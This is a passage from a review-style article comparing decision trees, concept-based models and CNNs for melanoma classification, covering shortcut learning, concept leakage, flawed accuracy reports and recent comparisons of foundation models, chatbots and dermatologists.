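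Reports of shortcuts need checking as well. In September 2026, Yesil Science's *AI model detects melanoma with high accuracy* (2026) described a new classifier as having a "reliance on image borders". The underlying study is a preprint by Baran and Karakoyun, who combined a CNN and a vision transformer and tested the combination on 1,199 ISIC images. The classifier missed 76 of 621 melanomas and wrongly flagged 52 of 578 benign lesions. The only evidence that it relies on borders is heat maps for two of the false alarms, which highlighted artefacts near the edge of the image. Two heat maps cannot show that the model generally relies on borders. The researchers could test this by cropping the edges off all the images and counting how many classifications change.

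### Whether trees escape shortcuts

A decision tree that receives only asymmetry, colours and diameter has no input that records whether a ruler is in the image. If a tree does use a suspicious feature, such as the name of the hospital, anyone can notice it in the list of features, and the developers can delete it and grow the tree again. In the CNN that Dreyer and colleagues examined, deleting the units linked to a shortcut left most of the shortcut's influence in place.

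Measurements can still introduce shortcuts. Suppose a doctor has drawn a violet line next to a brown, symmetrical mole 5 mm wide, and the segmentation program includes the line in the lesion. The colour program may then detect blue-grey. When a missed melanoma counts as 10 false alarms, the four-node tree from the previous section should class this mole as benign, because it is small and has no blue-grey. The false blue-grey reading instead sends it to the node for blue-grey lesions without asymmetry on both axes, which the tree flags. Dark corners in the image can cause similar errors, since a brightness cut-off may label them as lesion. Discarding marked images, as Gareau and colleagues did, avoids some of these errors.

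An error such as mistaking ink for blue-grey colour is easier to catch in a tree than in a CNN, because an overlay can mark the pixels behind the answer "blue-grey present" and the doctor can see that they lie on the ink. Larger collections of labelled artefacts would also help developers test their measuring programs. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes one for ISIC 2019, in which annotators outlined the ink marks by hand.

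Other shortcuts are harder to spot because the features have sensible names. If a program measures diameter in pixels and most melanomas in the training data come from a clinic that photographs lesions at higher magnification, a question about diameter partly identifies the clinic. A doctor who reads "diameter above 140 pixels" would find nothing wrong with it.

The advantage disappears when a tree or forest receives its features from a CNN, as in the hybrid systems above. These features are unnamed numbers, any of which might reflect rulers or ink in the image.

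No published study appears to have directly compared how often decision trees and CNNs make errors because of shortcuts such as relying on ink marks, rulers or colour tints. Researchers could test this by adding the same marks, rulers and tints to a set of photographs and counting how many diagnoses change in each classifier. For now, the case for trees is that people can find and remove their shortcuts more easily.

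## Networks that name clinical signs first, with rules on top

In a concept model, a neural network predicts named clinical signs, such as an atypical pigment network, and a rule, tree or weighted sum derives the diagnosis from those signs. The readable step is therefore part of the calculation. A surrogate tree, by contrast, can give the wrong reason for a diagnosis because the network did not use the tree to reach that diagnosis.

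### From photograph to signs to diagnosis

For a photograph x and m signs, a concept model calculates

ŷ = h(g₁(x), g₂(x), …, gₘ(x))

where g₁(x) is the network's probability that the first sign is present, and h turns the signs into a diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave this design its usual name. The signs are the bottleneck, because h receives nothing else from the photograph.

Only the rule stage, h, is readable. The stage that detects the signs, g, is as opaque as any other CNN, so a doctor can see that the model detected an atypical pigment network but not how. The doctor can still look at the lesion and judge whether the sign is there.

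Suppose h is the seven-point checklist, which classifies a lesion as melanoma if it scores at least three points. The neural network gives a probability of 0.62 for an atypical pigment network, 0.85 for irregular streaks and less than 0.1 for every other sign. The program counts signs above 0.5 as present, so the lesion scores two points for the atypical pigment network and one for the streaks, and is classified as melanoma.

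The doctor then checks both signs. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network as one whose lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing. Irregular streaks are brown to black lines of uneven length at the lesion's edge, separate from the network. If the doctor decides the network lines are even and rejects the atypical network, the score drops to 1 and the verdict changes to benign.

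Many concept models learn how much weight to give each clinical sign instead of taking the weights from a checklist. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows a melanoma prediction in which a blue-white veil adds 0.76 to the score. Another concept adds 5.0, but it combines dark irregular blotches, asymmetric borders and mixed pigmentation. A doctor who sees the blotches but finds the border symmetrical cannot reject only the border part of that concept.

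### Learning rules over signs

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, built a concept model that learns its own logical rules. It works in four steps:

1. A CNN estimates the probability of each sign.
2. The program rounds each probability to yes or no.
3. Layers of AND and OR operations combine the answers into rules. A rule might apply, for example, to lesions with telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels) and either an ulcer or a crust.
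4. Each rule that applies adds its learned weights to the scores for "benign" and "malignant", and the higher score wins.

Training adjusts weights in small steps, which does not work for strict yes-or-no operations, so during training the program also runs smooth versions of AND and OR, built from multiplication, and uses them to decide how to adjust the weights. A penalty limits the complexity of the rules.

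The researchers trained the model on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of ordinary photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had labelled 48 signs on some of these images for the *SkinCon* dataset (2023). The model classified 76.0% of lesions correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best of the other concept models and 73.5% for one that used yes-or-no signs without logical rules. These gaps are no larger than the variation between test rounds.

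The difference was larger on DDI, a dataset the models had not seen in training. The rule model classified 73.5% of cases correctly and the runner-up 64.3%. Its lead was smaller on the F1 score, at 63.4% against 59.7% for the next best model. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, so a classifier scores lower if it mostly favours the more common class. Part of the rule model's lead in accuracy probably came from favouring that class.

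The study did not include an ordinary CNN for comparison, so its results cannot show how much the rules reduce accuracy. It also covered skin cancer in general, not just melanoma. For example, telangiectasia, one of the signs that the rules link to malignancy, is typical of basal cell carcinoma.

In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed Neuro-Symbolic Rule Distillation, which uses rules to write training texts. A program first learns rules about pairs of signs. For each training image, it selects the applicable rules for the correct diagnosis, merges them, and keeps only the statements that are true of that image. A template turns these into a short text that lists the signs present, the relevant signs absent, and the diagnosis. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model for images and text, to write such texts.

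For a new patient, the trained model outputs both the signs and the diagnosis. The diagnosis need not follow from the signs, so a doctor cannot check it the way they could check a checklist score. In this system, h is also opaque.

Yang and colleagues did compare their system with an ordinary CNN, InceptionV3. They used Fitzpatrick17k and Derm7pt, a collection of dermoscopic images on which clinicians labelled seven groups of signs:

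| Model | Derm7pt accuracy | Derm7pt F1 | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 81.8% | 55.0% | 88.0% | 55.0% |
| Signs, then a weighted sum | 79.5% | 50.9% | 88.4% | 52.8% |
| Signs, then learned logical rules | 79.8% | 58.3% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Rule distillation | 80.8% | 60.0% | 88.7% | 61.7% |

Rule distillation and the CNN were almost equally accurate. On Derm7pt the CNN classified four more of the 395 lesions correctly, and on Fitzpatrick17k rule distillation classified four more of 644 correctly. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, count 101 melanomas in Derm7pt's official test set, so a program that never flagged melanoma would be 74% accurate. Rule distillation's higher F1 scores are better evidence in its favor. The results suggest that naming signs first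 need not reduce accuracy much, at least on small datasets like these.

### How much the signs can reveal

Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*, asked how accurate a diagnosis from signs could be if every sign were detected correctly. They used dermatologists' labels for 3,230 SkinCon images instead of the photographs themselves. The dermatologists had marked about three signs per image, so the images had only 813 different descriptions. One of these, a plaque with erythema (a raised, red patch), covered 11% of the images.

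Any fixed rule gives lesions with the same description the same diagnosis. It does best by choosing the most common diagnosis for each description, so its accuracy cannot exceed

ceiling = (1/n) × Σ (largest number of lesions with the same diagnosis, for each description)

If ten lesions have the same description, and seven are naevi and three melanomas, the most accurate rule classifies all ten as naevi and gets seven right. Optimal-tree algorithms use this limit on accuracy to help discard bad trees.

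The ceiling on accuracy was 38.9% for the 113 diseases in the data, 77.6% for nine broad categories, and 82.2% for three groups (benign, malignant and non-neoplastic). Always choosing the most common of the nine categories would give 65.1%. Even these ceilings are optimistic, because a description that occurs only once always counts as correctly diagnosed. An ordinary CNN does not have this ceiling, since it can use anything in the photograph.

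Huang and colleagues also built a classifier, linking the signs and diseases in a knowledge graph, a network of connected facts. They added 20 rules from standard dermatology, such as that telangiectasia with a papule or nodule indicates basal cell carcinoma. A neural network then compared each lesion's signs with the diseases in the graph. Its balanced accuracy, the share of lesions recognised in each category, averaged across categories, was 41.1%, compared with 25.7% for the strongest simpler method and a ceiling of 62.3%. Overall accuracy fell from 67.4% to 51.9% because the network called fewer lesions inflammatory, the most common category.

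One version detected 48% of the melanomas instead of 33%, but the test set contained only about 20 melanomas. The network did best without the rules. In 71% of the errors, a training lesion from the wrongly predicted category had exactly the same signs as the misclassified lesion.

These ceilings do not apply directly to dermoscopy, because SkinCon's signs describe skin disease as it appears to the naked eye, and 65% of its images show inflammatory conditions. Dermoscopic signs are more specific to melanoma but still not conclusive. *BiomedXPro* (2025) reports that 59% of Derm7pt lesions with a blue-white veil and 53% of those with irregular streaks were melanomas. The seven yes-or-no signs on the checklist allow only 2⁷ = 128 descriptions, so many lesions in Derm7pt must share a description with others. Researchers could calculate the ceiling for Derm7pt in the same way.

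### Leakage

A concept model can bypass its bottleneck if its rules receive probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, because the probabilities can carry information beyond whether each sign is present. Suppose 50 naevi and 50 melanomas all lack streaks, so the true sign gives no information about the diagnosis. The network may still have learned to output a streak probability of 0.1 for the naevi and 0.3 for the melanomas. A tree that splits at 0.2 would then separate them perfectly, and a doctor reading the tree would think that streaks had decided the diagnosis.

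This is leakage, which occurs when a predicted sign has a higher information gain for the diagnosis than the true sign. In the example, the gain is 1 for the prediction and 0 for the true sign. Leakage can occur even when the sign predictions are accurate, as the network was right about streaks in all 100 lesions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that training teaches each unit to predict its sign but does not stop it from encoding other information.

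*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test, which is to replace the predicted signs with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something other than the signs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran a similar experiment on Derm7pt. They trained one concept model on clinicians' sign labels and another on labels from a general-purpose image-and-text model, then corrected the signs on lesions where a correction seemed likely to change the verdict:

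| Signs corrected per lesion | Clinicians' labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

The two models were about equally accurate at first, but the second became less accurate when it was given correct information. The researchers studied the same effect in an artificial task with pictures of robots. They gave models with automatic labels their own answers back, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with correct answers, so the models must have been using the exact probabilities.

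Rounding each sign to yes or no is therefore one remedy for leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), yes-or-no signs cannot leak if the network learns them separately from the diagnosis. Rounding can reduce accuracy, as it did in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, where the model with rounded signs and no logical rules scored 73.5% and a standard concept model 76.4%. Adding logical rules recovered most of the loss. But Gao and colleagues trained the sign network and the rules together, so the diagnosis could still influence which lesions got a "yes". Rounding limits leakage in such a model but does not eliminate it.

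Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because lists of signs are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be less accurate. He calls leakage benign if the model still becomes more accurate when an expert supplies correct signs, and proposes training models with this in mind. He also points out that an incomplete list limits what any concept model can explain.

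That last argument is weaker for melanoma checklists. A leak-free model with too few signs makes more mistakes, but its verdict depends only on its score, so a doctor can find them. With leakage, some of the evidence never appears in the score. Leakage also did not make up for a missing sign in the robot task. Three designs that let extra image information through were no more accurate than an ordinary network, even after the researchers corrected every listed sign.

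### Sign labels are expensive and disputed

Training a concept model requires a label for every sign on every image, so 48 signs require 48 labels per image. Datasets with such labels are therefore small. Derm7pt has 2,022 images, and PH2 has fewer. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates reduces the 3,230 labelled SkinCon images to 2,217, of which only 242 show dark skin.

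Experts also disagree about the signs. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists assessed 200 dermoscopic images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for streaks, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network and 0.35 for a blue-white veil. In *SkinCon*, two dermatologists who relabelled some Fitzpatrick17k images agreed with the original labels 92% of the time. But if this figure counts all 48 signs, someone who marked no signs would have agreed 93% of the time, because each image has only about three.

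Doctors can agree on a diagnosis without agreeing on the signs. In Silva-Clavería, Matas and Toledo-Pastrana (2024), *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, four dermatologists reached a kappa of 0.99 for the diagnosis but agreed poorly on some of its signs. For a disease like this, a network trained on the diagnosis has more consistent labels than one trained on the signs.

Labeling clinical signs could be cheaper if untrained people did it. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* found good to excellent agreement between experts as a group and untrained people using a game-like app. Patrício and colleagues avoid training on sign labels by using a pretrained image-and-text model to detect the signs and a language model to turn them into a diagnosis. On Derm7pt, their best version had a balanced accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 77.6%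 for a standard concept model.

However, a doctor cannot inspect how a language model gets from the signs to a diagnosis, as they could with a rule. When Patrício and colleagues gave two language models the same expert-identified signs for the Derm7pt lesions, one reached a balanced accuracy of 81.1% and the other 72.6%, so the difference came from the second stage.

### When the network gets a sign wrong

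A readable rule can make a wrongly detected sign more convincing. If the lesion in the checklist example actually has a normal pigment network, the doctor sees a false alarm supported by a correct sum and a medically sensible reason. Errors about signs are common. On Derm7pt, about 23% of the statements about signs that Yang and colleagues' model wrote were wrong. Patrício and colleagues also found that wrongly detected signs led their language models to wrong diagnoses, especially on HAM10000.

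Doctors can correct the signs that a network gets wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this on 73 Derm7pt lesions for which their model had given a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong sign. They replaced the wrong signs with the clinicians' labels, an average of 2.3 per lesion, and had the model diagnose the lesions again. Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, which means that 20 of the 73 diagnoses became correct. A standard concept model gained 4.1 percentage points with 6.6 corrections per lesion.

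The test favoured correction because the researchers chose only lesions that the model had misdiagnosed. In a clinic, doctors would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, so they would also correct signs on lesions that the model had diagnosed correctly, and some of those diagnoses could become wrong.

Doctors' corrections can also be wrong. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who judged each sign correctly 80% of the time. With this expert's corrections, a standard concept model achieved only 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. Dermatologists often disagree about atypical pigment networks, so the doctor in the checklist example might be wrong to reject that sign. If the lesion was a melanoma, the correction would overturn a correct diagnosis.

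## Accuracy on images of single lesions

A classifier that doctors can check is of little use to patients if it misses many more melanomas than a black box. The best way to measure how much accuracy is lost by using a decision tree instead of a CNN is to train both on the same photographs and test them on photographs from another source. Few studies come close to this. In the best of them, the CNN was clearly more accurate. The studies in which trees were at least as accurate as CNNs are small or contain errors that make their figures unreliable.

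Most of the tree-based models in these studies are ensembles. A single readable tree using the same features would probably be further behind the CNN in accuracy than the ensembles were.

### Comparisons on the same images

Brutti, La Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Benign vs. Malignant Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Image Classification*, trained boosted trees and a CNN on the same sets of 19,932 images, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. They repeated the training ten times with different selections of images. They tested every version on the 200 PH2 images, which they had not used in training.

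The trees used seven software measurements of each lesion, four of shape and three of colour. The CNN was Inception-v3, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, which Brutti and colleagues trained further on the skin images. They removed images with pen marks and 111 images with coloured patches. All 111 showed benign lesions, so a CNN could have learned to associate patches with benign lesions.

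Brutti and colleagues report a specificity of 44.5% for the trees and 75.5% for the CNN. But their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity fit together only if about 80% of the test images counted as "positive", and in PH2 it is the benign lesions that make up 80%. Their "specificity" is therefore almost certainly the share of melanomas flagged. With the labels put right, the average results are:

| | Boosted trees | CNN | Always answering "benign" |
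|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged, out of 40 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Benign lesions left alone, out of 160 | 130 | 141 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 85.4% | 80% |

The CNN was better on both kinds of lesion, and the trees missed more than half of the melanomas. Brutti and colleagues suspect the outlining step, but it failed on only 7.5% of the malignant and 6.1% of the benign training images, which seems too few to explain the whole gap. The trees' seven measurements also leave out dermoscopic structures such as streaks and atypical pigment networks, which a CNN can learn to use.

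Both methods did well on held-back images from the collections used for training, and the CNN's advantage became clear on PH2. But CNNs do not always transfer well to other collections. Brutti and colleagues cite another CNN, trained on ISIC images, that reached only 76% accuracy on PH2, which is worse than calling every lesion benign.

Gareau and colleagues compared a CNN, a ResNet-50, with an ensemble that took the median score of about a dozen methods, including single trees and a random forest. On their 349 Barcelona images, the ensemble did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.85) against 0.67 (0.63 to 0.71) for the CNN. When the researchers repeatedly drew one run of the ensemble and one of the CNN at random, the ensemble had the higher AUC 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

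This result is inconclusive. Each run tested the ensemble on a quarter of the lesions, about 87, of which some 28 were melanomas, so its AUC depended heavily on which lesions fell into the test set. The random draws did not pair runs that shared the same test lesions, so they mix the difference between the methods with chance differences between test sets. The researchers ran the CNN only ten times, which took 52 hours and gives only a rough idea of how much its AUC varies. They ran the ensemble 1,000 times in 150 seconds, after about three hours of calculating biomarkers, but those runs all reused the same 349 lesions.

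The small dataset also favored the ensemble, because a few hundred images are too few to teach a network with about 20 million adjustable weights much. Gareau and colleagues expect both methods to improve with more images. They cite an AUC of 0.91 for a CNN trained on about 130,000 images, although that network was tested on different lesions. As described earlier, they chose the biomarkers using all the lesions, including those later used for testing, and discarded 319 images that the CNN could have scored. The study supports the narrower claim that measured features can compete with a CNN when a clinic has only a few hundred images. It does not show how a single readable tree would have performed on these lesions.

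Fisher, Rees and Bertrand, in *Classification of Ten Skin Lesion Classes*, found hardly any difference in accuracy between a decision tree and a deep neural network on 1,300 ordinary photographs of ten kinds of lesion. They arranged the tree's questions by hand. At each question, the program finds the training lesions with the most similar measurements and takes their majority answer, a method called k-nearest neighbours. A doctor could follow the path and look at the similar lesions, but most of the measurements are co-occurrence statistics, which a doctor cannot see on the skin.

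| Task | Nearest-neighbour method | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Ten classes, with extra networks for easily confused pairs | not tested | 80.1% |
| Eight classes, after merging similar ones | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Cancer (or pre-cancer) or not | 87.4% | 91.3% |

The difference between 78.1% and 80.1% is 26 lesions. Fisher and colleagues doubt that the smaller gap, between the tree and the plain ResNet-50, is statistically significant. The CNN leads by about 51 lesions in separating cancer from harmless lesions, the task that matters most to a patient. The tree's figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose its features and the order of its questions using the same 1,300 lesions.

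The tree classified 54 of the 76 melanomas correctly. It classified 13 of the others as intraepithelial carcinoma (an early skin cancer) and nine as a benign growth. It classified none as a naevus (mole), which is surprising because the two often look alike. One question in the tree, based on two measurements, separated melanoma, intraepithelial carcinoma and dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule) from most of the other classes with 100% accuracy. These three conditions have no obvious feature in common that naevi lack. A difference in photography or image processing between the classes could explain the result, and the CNN could have relied on the same difference. Testing on photographs from another clinic would show whether the separation comes from the lesions themselves.

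Reddy and Parvathy report the largest lead for a decision tree. In *Accurate Detection and Classification of Melanoma Skin Cancer Using Decision Tree Algorithm* (2022), their tree classified 85.6% of images correctly and their CNN 75.6%. The "sample size of 10" in each group refers to ten runs of the program, not ten patients. A significance test across runs therefore shows only that the difference recurs when the same programs run again on the same images. More runs would make the result look more significant without adding any lesions.

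The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The ten listed runs average 82.7% for the tree and 72.7% for the CNN, and the headline figure for the CNN is higher than any of its ten runs. The paper gives a total of 1,300 images, but its 800 melanomas and 700 other lesions add up to 1,500. Reddy and Parvathy do not describe the tree's features, so readers cannot tell whether a doctor could understand it. They also list the disease name among the inputs, which would have given the program the answer if they meant it literally. These problems make the study unusable as evidence for either method.

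### Trees that depend on a doctor or a CNN

Some high scores for trees depend on a person or another program having already done the hardest part, identifying the features in the image. *Skin cancer classification using explainable artificial intelligence on pre-extracted image features* (Khater, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) classified the PH2 lesions as common naevi, atypical naevi or melanomas from seven clinical signs recorded in the dataset, such as asymmetry, the type of pigment network and the number of colours. XGBoost and a single decision tree both reached 94%, so the more readable model was just as accurate on these signs.

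In a clinic, however, a doctor or a program would first have to recognise the signs. The boosted trees of Brutti and colleagues reached only 73.8% on the same 200 images when software measured the signs. The two studies had different tasks and training data, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that automatic measurement loses much of the information. The 94% figure may also be partly circular, because "atypical naevus" is largely a judgement about appearance.

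Khater and colleagues cite CNNs from other studies that scored about 95% and 98.6% on PH2, with different classes and test images, rather than training a CNN on the same images. Even if all 200 images had been used for testing, a score of 94% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%, so these figures are not enough to rank the methods.

In *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection*, Tera, Chinthaginjala and colleagues (2026) report 95.94% accuracy on HAM10000 for a majority vote of a random forest and two boosted ensembles. Of the 2,353 candidate features, 2,048 came from a pretrained CNN, ResNet-50, and an algorithm kept the most useful, typically 150 to 200. The trees therefore mainly classified features that a CNN had extracted. Tera and colleagues did not test ResNet-50 with its own final layer, so their results do not show whether the trees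 improved on it.

The size of the gain from voting is also suspicious. The three ensembles classified 85.8%, 88.2% and 91.5% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, at least two of them would be right on 96.4% of the images, which is almost exactly the reported result. But ensembles trained on the same images and features tend to fail on the same difficult lesions, so voting usually helps much less.

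### Why published scores are often too high

Researchers often augment a dataset by adding rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each photograph. This is harmless if they set the test images aside first. If they make the copies first and then split the whole collection at random, the test set will contain many near-duplicates of training images. For example, if there are ten versions of each photograph and 20% of all versions go to the test set, a test image has no other version in the training set only if the other nine also went to the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁹, about one in two million.

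Pattnaik, Pattnaik and colleagues (2025), in *Skin Lesion Image Classification With Tree-Based Ensembles*, may have made this mistake. They took 8,000 dermoscopic images of four kinds of lesion, made ten variants of each, and say that they tested on a 20% share. That would be 1,600 of the original images, but they report 957 basal cell carcinomas misclassified as benign keratoses and 1,520 errors in the opposite direction, a total of 2,477. The test set must therefore have included altered copies. The score could still be sound if the researchers split the images before making the copies, but the paper does not say that they did.

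The abstract and body of that paper also seem to describe different experiments. The abstract reports that gradient boosting had an accuracy of 89% and an average F1 score of 0.88, and that the tree ensembles matched a small CNN at detecting melanoma. The body describes one combined model with an average F1 score of 0.79 and gives no CNN results, so the paper has no data to support the claim that trees matched a CNN. The combined model separated melanomas from naevi almost perfectly but often confused basal cell carcinomas with benign keratoses. As with the tree of Fisher and colleagues, the near-perfect separation is suspicious, and a difference between the image sources may have helped the model.

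Tera and colleagues say they split the images before augmentation, but they appear to have split them afterward. They report 291 correctly classified vascular lesions in the test set, whereas HAM10000 contains only 142 images of vascular lesions. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe splitting the data after balancing it.

Several photographs of the same patient cause a milder version of this problem. If one is in the training set and another in the test set, a program can score well by recognising the same mole, skin or lighting. *Deep Learning-Based Classification System for Facial Pigmented Lesions* (2025) names this as its most serious limitation, because the researchers split their data by image and not by patient. Tera and colleagues split their data by lesion but could not split it by patient. A CNN has the most capacity to memorise such details, but a forest with hundreds of texture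 features can do it too. A small tree that uses asymmetry and colour has much less capacity to do this.

Unequal class sizes also inflate accuracy. Of the 10,015 images in HAM10000, 6,705 show naevi, so a program that always answers "naevus" is 67% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the seven classes, is only 14%. If the only question is whether a lesion is a melanoma, a program that always answers "no" is 89% accurate, because only 1,113 of the images show melanomas.

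According to the review *Navigating the AI tide*, many of the high accuracies in dermatology come from two-class tasks, such as distinguishing melanoma from naevus, and performance drops significantly when a program has to choose among many diagnoses. An accuracy of 78% over ten classes may therefore be a better result than 85% over two.

Finally, many researchers test only on images from the collection they trained on, but a new clinic may have different patients, cameras and diseases. Rikhye et al. (2024) found that a different mix of skin conditions mattered when a dermatology model was used in a new setting, rather than demographics or photography. But photography can still change the diagnosis of individual lesions. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports that rotating images or making other simple changes to them caused melanoma CNNs to misclassify 6.5% to 22% of lesions.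 Rotation barely affects a lesion's diameter or colour count, so a tree with such inputs would probably be more consistent.

Gareau and colleagues list MelaFind, an older commercial melanoma detector, with 98% sensitivity and 44% specificity in a preliminary study. They list the commercial version with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 10%. The lesions in the later test may have been harder, but a clinic that relied on the preliminary figure would have expected far fewer needless biopsies than the later figure implies.

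### What a fair comparison would need

Each of these problems has a remedy, and a convincing comparison of trees and CNNs would have to apply all of them:

- Keep all photographs of a patient on the same side of the split, and make altered copies of the training images only.
- Choose the features, the size of the tree and the thresholds without using the test lesions.
- Test on lesions from a clinic that supplied no training images, and report how common melanoma is there.
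- Count the lesions that the measuring program cannot handle, for example by treating them as flagged.
- Put as much effort into tuning one method as the other, and pretrain the CNN.
- Compare how many melanomas each method flags when both raise false alarms on the same share of benign lesions.
- Report a single readable tree separately from the ensembles.

The test set would also need many melanomas to estimate sensitivity precisely. PH2 has 40. If a classifier flags 36 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 96%. If it flags 90 of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%.

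Testing both methods on the same lesions helps, because only the lesions on which they disagree reveal a difference in accuracy. Suppose that, among 100 melanomas, a CNN flags 13 that a tree misses, and the tree flags seven that the CNN misses. The CNN's sensitivity is then six percentage points higher. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the test would not show that the CNN was better.

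Brutti and colleagues meet more of these conditions than the other studies. They trained both methods on the same images, tested them on an outside set and reported how often the outlining failed. But they tested on only 40 melanomas, gave the trees just seven measurements and did not report a single readable tree. Their study is good evidence that a CNN beats trees built on simple shape and colour measurements. It does not show how well trees would do with better measurements of the signs dermatologists use.

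### Deep models and dermatologists in 2026

The CNNs in these comparisons are older designs, and newer networks are considerably better. Anriot and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, compared three models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, which included rare and atypical lesions. Each physician was tested on 100 of these cases. One model was a first-generation CNN. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. PanDerm's developers pretrained it on more than two million images of skin disease from 11 institutions (*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 2025).

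In *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), LaGrego gives further details, including the results for the least experienced physicians. The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories:

| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
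| PanDerm with dermoscopic images, clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The best model was nearly as accurate as the most experienced physicians and 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the older CNN. A tree that matched a ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 might therefore still be less accurate than current networks. PanDerm did worse when it also received clinical photographs and patient data.

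The ranking changed when the task was only to classify a lesion as benign or malignant. The image-only PanDerm had an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 94%, compared with 0.78 and 65% for the physicians' combined judgement. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70% if this was measured at the same threshold as the specificity. The expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. Lowering the model's threshold would bring its sensitivity closer to theirs but cause more false alarms. The physicians judged photographs and case notes and could not examine the patient's other moles, so the study does not reproduce a full examination.

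General-purpose AI models performed less well than specialised ones in a test by a dermatologist, Magnus Lynch, on 25 October 2026. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch gave 200 lesions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both of which process images as well as text. The third contestant was Inception-v3, the design that Brutti and colleagues had used. Lynch retrained it on 68,011 skin images in about twenty minutes, after removing every photograph of the test patients. All three saw a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each lesion and chose among six diagnoses:

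| Diagnosis (number of lesions) | Inception-v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer (20) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Naevus (50) | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| All (200) | 125 | 84 | 85 |

The CNN's overall lead of about 40 lesions is too large to be chance, but its lead on the 30 melanomas could be. The test lesions were difficult, since doctors had biopsied all of them, including the harmless ones. This may be one reason Inception-v3 correctly diagnosed only 13 of 30 melanomas here, while the version trained by Brutti and colleagues detected 30 of 40. Choosing among six diagnoses is also harder than deciding whether a lesion is benign or malignant.

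Some wrong answers were more dangerous than others. Inception-v3 labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as a naevus or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which are both harmless. GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 as basal cell carcinoma, which is the wrong cancer but would still lead to treatment or a biopsy. But it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions when only 25 had it, so it would also have alarmed many patients with harmless lesions. For at least one melanoma, on a patient's ear, both general-purpose models labelled the patient as safe to discharge, while the CNN classified the lesion correctly.

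Neither Lynch nor Anriot and colleagues included a decision tree or an ensemble that worked from measured features, so it is unknown how such a classifier compares with a foundation model like PanDerm on the same lesions. The evidence suggests that a tree would need much better automatic measurements than those of Brutti and colleagues to approach such a model's accuracy.

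## Accuracy when every lesion on the body is scanned

In the comparisons above, a doctor had already chosen each lesion to photograph. Before that, someone has to look over the whole skin, which can have hundreds of moles, and decide which ones need a closer look. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration set this task in its ISIC 2024 competition, a far larger test of boosted trees and neural networks than any of the studies above. Trees using measurements beat networks using images, and a combination of the two did best.

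### The lesions and the scanner

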